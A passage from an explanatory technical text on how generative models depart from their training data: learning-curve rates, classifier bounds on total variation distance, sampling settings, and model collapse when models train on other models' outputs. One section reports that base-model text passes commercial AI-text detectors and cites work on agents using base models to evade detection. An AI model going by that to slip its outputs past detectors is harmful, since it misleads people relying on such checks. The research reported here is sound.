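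These figures, at least the FID ones, describe models that grow along with their data. Pai and colleagues instead kept each network the same size as the data grew. Their largest network's FID fell from 59.9 with 4,000 pictures to 28.5 with 250,000, roughly as n^(−0.18).

| Quantity | Falls as | Extra data to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| FID, network and computation growing with the data | n^(−0.54) | 3.6 times |
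| Loss above a fitted constant, 8 × 8 pictures | n^(−0.3) | 10 times |
| Loss above a fitted constant, 16 × 16 pictures | n^(−0.26) | 14 times |
| FID, network of fixed size | n^(−0.18) | 47 times |
| Worst-case total variation distance, 19 dimensions, two derivatives | n^(−2/23) | 2,900 times |

The rows use different measures of error. The FID is a squared distance, so if it falls as n^(−0.54), the distance falls as n^(−0.27), and halving the distance takes 13 times the data. Small KL divergences likewise behave like squared total variation distances. If the loss above the constant is the KL divergence, its rate of n^(−0.3) guarantees only an upper bound on the total variation distance that falls as n^(−0.15), and halving that bound takes about 100 times the data.

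A program that replayed a large set of stored photographs would have an excellent FID, as it would an excellent maximum mean discrepancy. The rate of n^(−2/23) applies to the smooth density in 19 dimensions that is hardest to estimate, which photographs need not resemble.

The learning curves are therefore consistent with the lower bounds. They show that the features of photographs are easier to match than a worst-case density, and that current models still improve with more data. Each curve covers a limited range of sample sizes, however, and one that looks like a power law over a 60-fold range may bend at larger sizes.

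### What a classifier can prove

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and one such event is that a classifier labels an item as generated. If a classifier gives this label to 90% of a model's outputs and 2% of real items, the distance is at least 0.88. If the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by g, the distance is at least g, however the classifier works. The rates must be measured on items the classifier was not trained on, and with 256 items of each kind the gap has a standard error of up to about 0.04.

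A small gap does not show that the distance is small, because a classifier that never labels anything as generated has a gap of zero for every model. The lower bound also holds for a score between 0 and 1, so if its average differs by g between two sources, the distance between them is at least g.

Commercial detectors of AI-written text provide such scores. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, took the first sentences of 256 passages written by people and had language models continue them. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions tuned to follow instructions. The table shows two detectors' average estimates of the probability that a person wrote the continuations by Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

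| Detector | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 96.7% | 30.3% |
| Pangram | 98.8% | 17.1% |

Ignoring sampling error, Pangram's scores imply a total variation distance of at least 0.82 between the base model and the tuned model, and GPTZero's imply at least 0.66. Neither detector's scores imply much about the distance between the base model and human writers. If human continuations score at least as high as the base model's, the two scores differ by at most 1.2 percentage points for Pangram and 3.3 for GPTZero.

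Base models may still write very differently from humans in ways that these detectors miss. Xu and colleagues suggest that detectors respond mainly to traces of instruction tuning. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) reports that a newer version of Pangram labels some base-model text as machine-written, though less often for larger models.

### Deliberate departures from the training distribution

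Some of the difference between a model's outputs and its training data is intentional. Developers often change how a model samples or train it further for a different purpose, and more data from the original population would not reduce the difference this creates.

Language models commonly use a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the parcel example, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 after rescaling. Even a perfect model sampled this way is at a total variation distance of 1/6 from the population. The distance grows with the length of the sequence and is about 0.91 for a record of 100 independent parcels. At a temperature near zero, the program almost always forecasts one day.

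Another common setting, top-p, removes the least likely options for each next piece of text. A top-p of 0.95 keeps the smallest set of options whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. Suppose a model's probabilities are exactly right and the cut removes 3% of the probability at each step. A person writing 100 pieces of text avoids all the removed options with probability 0.97^100, or about 5%, while the model with the cut always avoids them. The total variation distance between the person's distribution and the model's is therefore at least 0.95.

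Xu and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.95 and a temperature of 1. Even without estimation error, the top-p truncation probably put their base models' outputs far from human text in total variation distance, yet the detectors rated them as human. A classifier with access to the model's probabilities could detect that the truncated tokens never appear, but the commercial detectors evidently did not.

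Image generators use guidance to make pictures fit their captions more closely. The program makes one guess at the clean picture with the caption and one without it, and then moves further in the direction of the difference:

guided guess = guess without caption + w × (guess with caption − guess without caption).

With w = 1, this is the ordinary guess with the caption, and developers often choose a larger w. Suppose that each picture is a single number, that all pictures together follow a standard normal distribution, and that those with a certain caption have an average of 1 and a variance of 0.5. With exact denoisers and w = 3, the simplest generating program produces numbers with an average of 2 and a variance of 0.125. These outputs are more typical of the caption and much less varied than the real pictures with that caption. The total variation distance between the two is 0.68, and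 none of it comes from error in the denoisers.

Instruction tuning changes the model itself to produce helpful answers rather than continuations that match the web. The distance of at least 0.82 between the two versions of Llama-3-8B is therefore no sign that either was poorly trained. A classifier test on a finished chatbot measures the combined effect of estimation error, tuning and sampling settings. To isolate the estimation error, researchers have to test the base model with a temperature of 1, no top-p cut and no guidance. Sampling settings don't affect held-out loss, which depends only on the probabilities that the model computes.

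## Training a model on another model's samples

Model outputs published on the web can enter the training data of later models, which then learn the earlier models' errors. In the simplest version of this process, the first model learns from n real examples, and each later model learns only from n samples of the model before it. The models drift away from the population even if each one fits its training set perfectly, because every training set is finite.

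### Refitting a normal distribution

Suppose the first model trains on 100 examples from a normal distribution with variance 1, and each later model trains on 100 samples from the model before it. Each model is the normal distribution that fits its training set by maximum likelihood, so its mean is the sample average and its variance is the average squared distance of the examples from that average. The examples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance is on average only (n − 1)/n times the true variance, or 99% for n = 100. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100, about 37% of the original.

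The mean also shifts in each round, by a random amount whose variance is a hundredth of the current model's variance. After 100 rounds these shifts add up to a variance of 0.63, so the model's mean is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation away from the true one. If many laboratories ran the process separately and pooled their outputs, the pool would still have a variance of about 1 (0.37 within each laboratory's outputs plus 0.63 between laboratories), but each laboratory's outputs would cluster around a different wrong mean.

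Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate but does not prevent the collapse. The expected variance stays at 1 only because a few chains of models end up with very large variances. In a typical chain the variance still shrinks, because a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original value. The median variance after 100 rounds is about 0.36.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove an upper bound on how long this takes. With n examples per round, the chance that the standard deviation still exceeds a fraction ε of its starting value after k rounds is at most (1/ε) exp(−k/(4n − 1)). With 100 examples per round, the standard deviation is below a tenth of its starting value after about 2,800 rounds, with at least 99% probability. The number of rounds needed for this guarantee grows roughly in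 proportion to n, reaching about 28 million with a million examples per round.

### Items that drop out

For discrete items such as words, a model that only repeats its training samples is the empirical distribution. An item with probability 1/n is absent from n samples with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is about 37% for any large n. If the item is absent, the model gives it probability zero, and no later model in a chain where each trains on the previous one's samples can recover it. A model that smooths its frequencies could produce the item again, but it would also produce items that never existed.

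An item that appears in the first sample can disappear in any later round. An item with one copy in a sample has one copy in the next on average, but 37% of the time it has none. Let s_k be the chance that an item with one copy is still present after k rounds. Then s₀ = 1 and s_(k+1) is approximately 1 − exp(−s_k), so s_k falls roughly as 2/k. An item with c copies in the first sample is still present after k rounds with probability 1 − (1 − s_k)^c.

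| Copies in the first sample | Chance of surviving 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | Over 99.99% | 86% | 18% |

The time until a word disappears is thus roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data. Suresh and colleagues also tested their formulas on a chain of simple language models that predict each word from the few before it. Each model learned from a million words or word pieces generated by the previous one, and the number of distinct words fell about as fast as the formulas predict.

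### Nine rounds with a language model

The best-known experiment is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The paper distinguishes three sources of error: the sample is finite, the model may be unable to represent the distribution, and training may not find the best model available. A model that draws at random from its list of training items has only the sampling error, because it copies the observed frequencies exactly. The paper shows that if each such model is trained on the previous one's samples, the chain eventually repeats a single item, and each item's chance of being the last one left equals its original probability.

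Their language-model experiment combines all three errors. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They then gave it each block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the training set and had it write the next 64. They fine-tuned the next model on this output, which was the same size as the original dataset. They continued for nine rounds and repeated the experiment five times.

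Perplexity on real text, the exponential of the average log-loss per token, was 115 before any fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on real text. Models fine-tuned on generated text had perplexities 20 to 28 points higher, between 54 and 62, which is an increase of 0.46 to 0.60 nats per token in both the loss and the KL divergence. By the ninth round, a model continued a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each training set also included a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

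The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably made the decline steeper. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling one at random. Like a low temperature, it changes the distribution in every round, whatever the sample size. The experiment therefore does not show how much damage finite samples would do alone.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that each round's data replace the previous round's. On the web, new text is added to the old. They analysed a chain of linear models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. Each model learns from its predecessors' outputs, with new random noise added.

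If the data accumulate, the outputs added in round i make up only 1/i of the training set. Their noise shifts the fitted weights by 1/i as much as it would if they were the whole set, and so adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total squared error is therefore 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first model's, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If each round's data replace the old, every round adds as much error as the first. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the first model's. The middle column is for training sets that grow as fast as the accumulated ones but contain only the latest model's outputs.

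| Round | New data replace old | Only new data, but more each round | All data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.635 |
| Limit | Infinite | Infinite | 1.645 |

The same sum applies to the normal distribution with 100 examples per round. If all the data accumulate, the mean is typically off by 0.13 after 100 rounds, instead of 0.8, and the expected variance is about 98% of the original, instead of 37%. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extend the π²/6 limit to many standard families of distributions when the number of rounds is fixed and the samples are very large.

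Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained chains of language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. The loss on held-out stories rose when each round's generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they accumulated. Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 made the loss rise faster than sampling at 1. Diffusion models that generate molecular shapes gave similar results over eight rounds. But the error of variational autoencoders trained on CelebA faces kept rising slowly even with accumulated data, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

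Accumulation limits the damage, but it does not make later models better than the first. In the linear example, all the information about the population is in the first round's data, and the generated data add only noise. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on the accumulated data is worse than one trained only on the real data.

### A chain that collapses anyway

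Keeping the original data protects some kinds of model but not all. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove that it protects maximum likelihood if the log probabilities change smoothly with the model's parameters and the population belongs to the model family. With n samples per round, the total variation error stays of order 1/√n after T rounds, even as the real share of the data goes to zero, and n only has to grow as a power of the logarithm of T.

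They then construct a family of densities for which the second model can fail even though the first is almost exactly right. The real data are uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of n observations falls slightly short of 1, and in this family the best fit to such a sample also puts a probability of roughly 1/(4n) on the range from 2 to 3, where no real data occur. When the first model generates n samples, there is about a 20% chance that at least one falls in that range. The family also contains densities with an extremely narrow spike there, and placing the spike on the stray sample raises the likelihood so much that the best fit does this even though it then fits the other samples poorly.

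This family depends on n. A more complicated family works for all n, though the number of rounds before collapse grows with n, arbitrarily slowly. Barzilai and Shamir think such failures are unlikely without abrupt changes of this kind, and that neural networks mostly meet their smoothness conditions, at least approximately. Their positive theorem still does not cover the error of a network that cannot represent the population.

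### How much new real data is enough

In practice, new real data arrive along with the generated data, and developers cannot reliably tell them apart. Turgeman and Tirer study this case for a normal distribution in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026). A fraction *a* of each new batch comes from the current model and the rest from the population, and the next model fits all the data collected so far without separating real from generated. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the estimates converge to the true values for any fixed *a* below 1.

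The speed at which the model's mean approaches the truth depends on a, the fraction of each batch that is generated. If the current mean is off by δ, the average of the new batch is off by about aδ, so pooling the data corrects the mean only slowly. After N examples, the squared error left from the early rounds has shrunk as N^(−2(1−a)). Ordinary sampling error shrinks as 1/N, so the early error dominates once more than half of each batch is generated.

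| Generated share of each batch | Squared error of the mean falls as | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 1/N | 2 times as much |
| 75% | N^(−0.5) | 4 times |
| 90% | N^(−0.2) | 32 times |
| 99% | N^(−0.02) | 10^15 times |
| 100% | Does not fall | No amount is enough |

In simulations, a pool of a million examples, about 100,000 of them real and the rest generated, was only about as informative as a hundred real examples. In a chain of diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, the FID always stayed better than its starting value when every round included some new real images, and it never improved when no round did. When the generated share was large, however, the FID stopped improving after some rounds, which the theory does not predict.

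Much of the slowdown comes from treating all the data alike. *Model non-collapse* (Kanabar and Gastpar, 2025) derives minimax limits for distributions over k outcomes when the learner knows what share of each batch is real but not which items are. Suppose the previous model of a die gave a six a probability of 17%, and 17.1% of the rolls in a new batch, which is 10% real, are sixes. The real rolls must then contain about 18% sixes, since 0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 18% = 17.1%. This correction multiplies the sampling error by ten, so a million mixed rolls are about as informative as 10,000 real ones, even though they contain 100,000.

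In general, n examples, of which a fraction r are real, are about as useful as nr² real examples. If r stays above some positive level, the effective sample size shrinks only by a constant factor and the rate of convergence is unchanged. If r goes to zero, the gap between learners that are told which examples are real and learners that aren't can grow without limit. The method also requires the previous model's exact probabilities, but the generated text on the web comes from many models in unknown proportions.

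*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes, much more pessimistically, that mixing in real data does not help unless the generated share goes to zero. Barzilai and Shamir point out that its setting is different, because the synthetic data come from a fixed source that differs from the population and does not improve as data accumulate. For example, if 1% of the data come from a source whose mean is off by half a standard deviation, the pooled mean is off by 0.005 standard deviations however large the sample. This error hardly matters with 1,000 examples, but it equals the sampling error at 40,000, beyond which more data help very little.

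### Results for real language models

For these simple distributions, the theoretical results do not conflict once their assumptions are clear. Part of the remaining dispute is about the word "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it in their theory for an error that grows without limit, but others, as Kanabar and Gastpar note, also use it for an error that falls more slowly than it would with real data. A chain with 90% generated data collapses only in the second sense.

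The experiments with language models are harder to reconcile, and most cover only one round of generated data. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters stayed within 3% of normal performance with up to 20% synthetic data, and that larger models tolerated about twice as much synthetic data as smaller ones. *Strong Model Collapse* found that larger models tolerated less when the synthetic data differed substantially from the real data. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), models trained on mixtures with 30%, 60% or 90% synthetic text consistently had a higher loss than models trained only on real text. But training first on good synthetic text and then on a fixed amount of real text gave a lower loss than training on the real text alone.

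According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), textbook-style synthetic text raised the loss on other kinds of text, especially when training data were scarce. Other kinds of synthetic text helped when used in the right proportion. Synthetic text can help because the model that generated it was trained on far more data than the new model will see, whereas in the theoretical chains every model's information comes from the same collection of data.

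Average loss can also hide the disappearance of rare items. Suppose a model only repeats its training set, and each round's n examples are 10% fresh real data and 90% samples from the previous model. An item with probability 1/n has the correct average frequency in the long run, because real data keep bringing it back. However, it is absent from about 67% of the training sets, compared with 37% if all the data were real, and it is correspondingly too common in the others. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) studies this kind of mixture and tries to predict, from measurements on a single round, how likely a model is to lose a rare kind of item within a given number of rounds.
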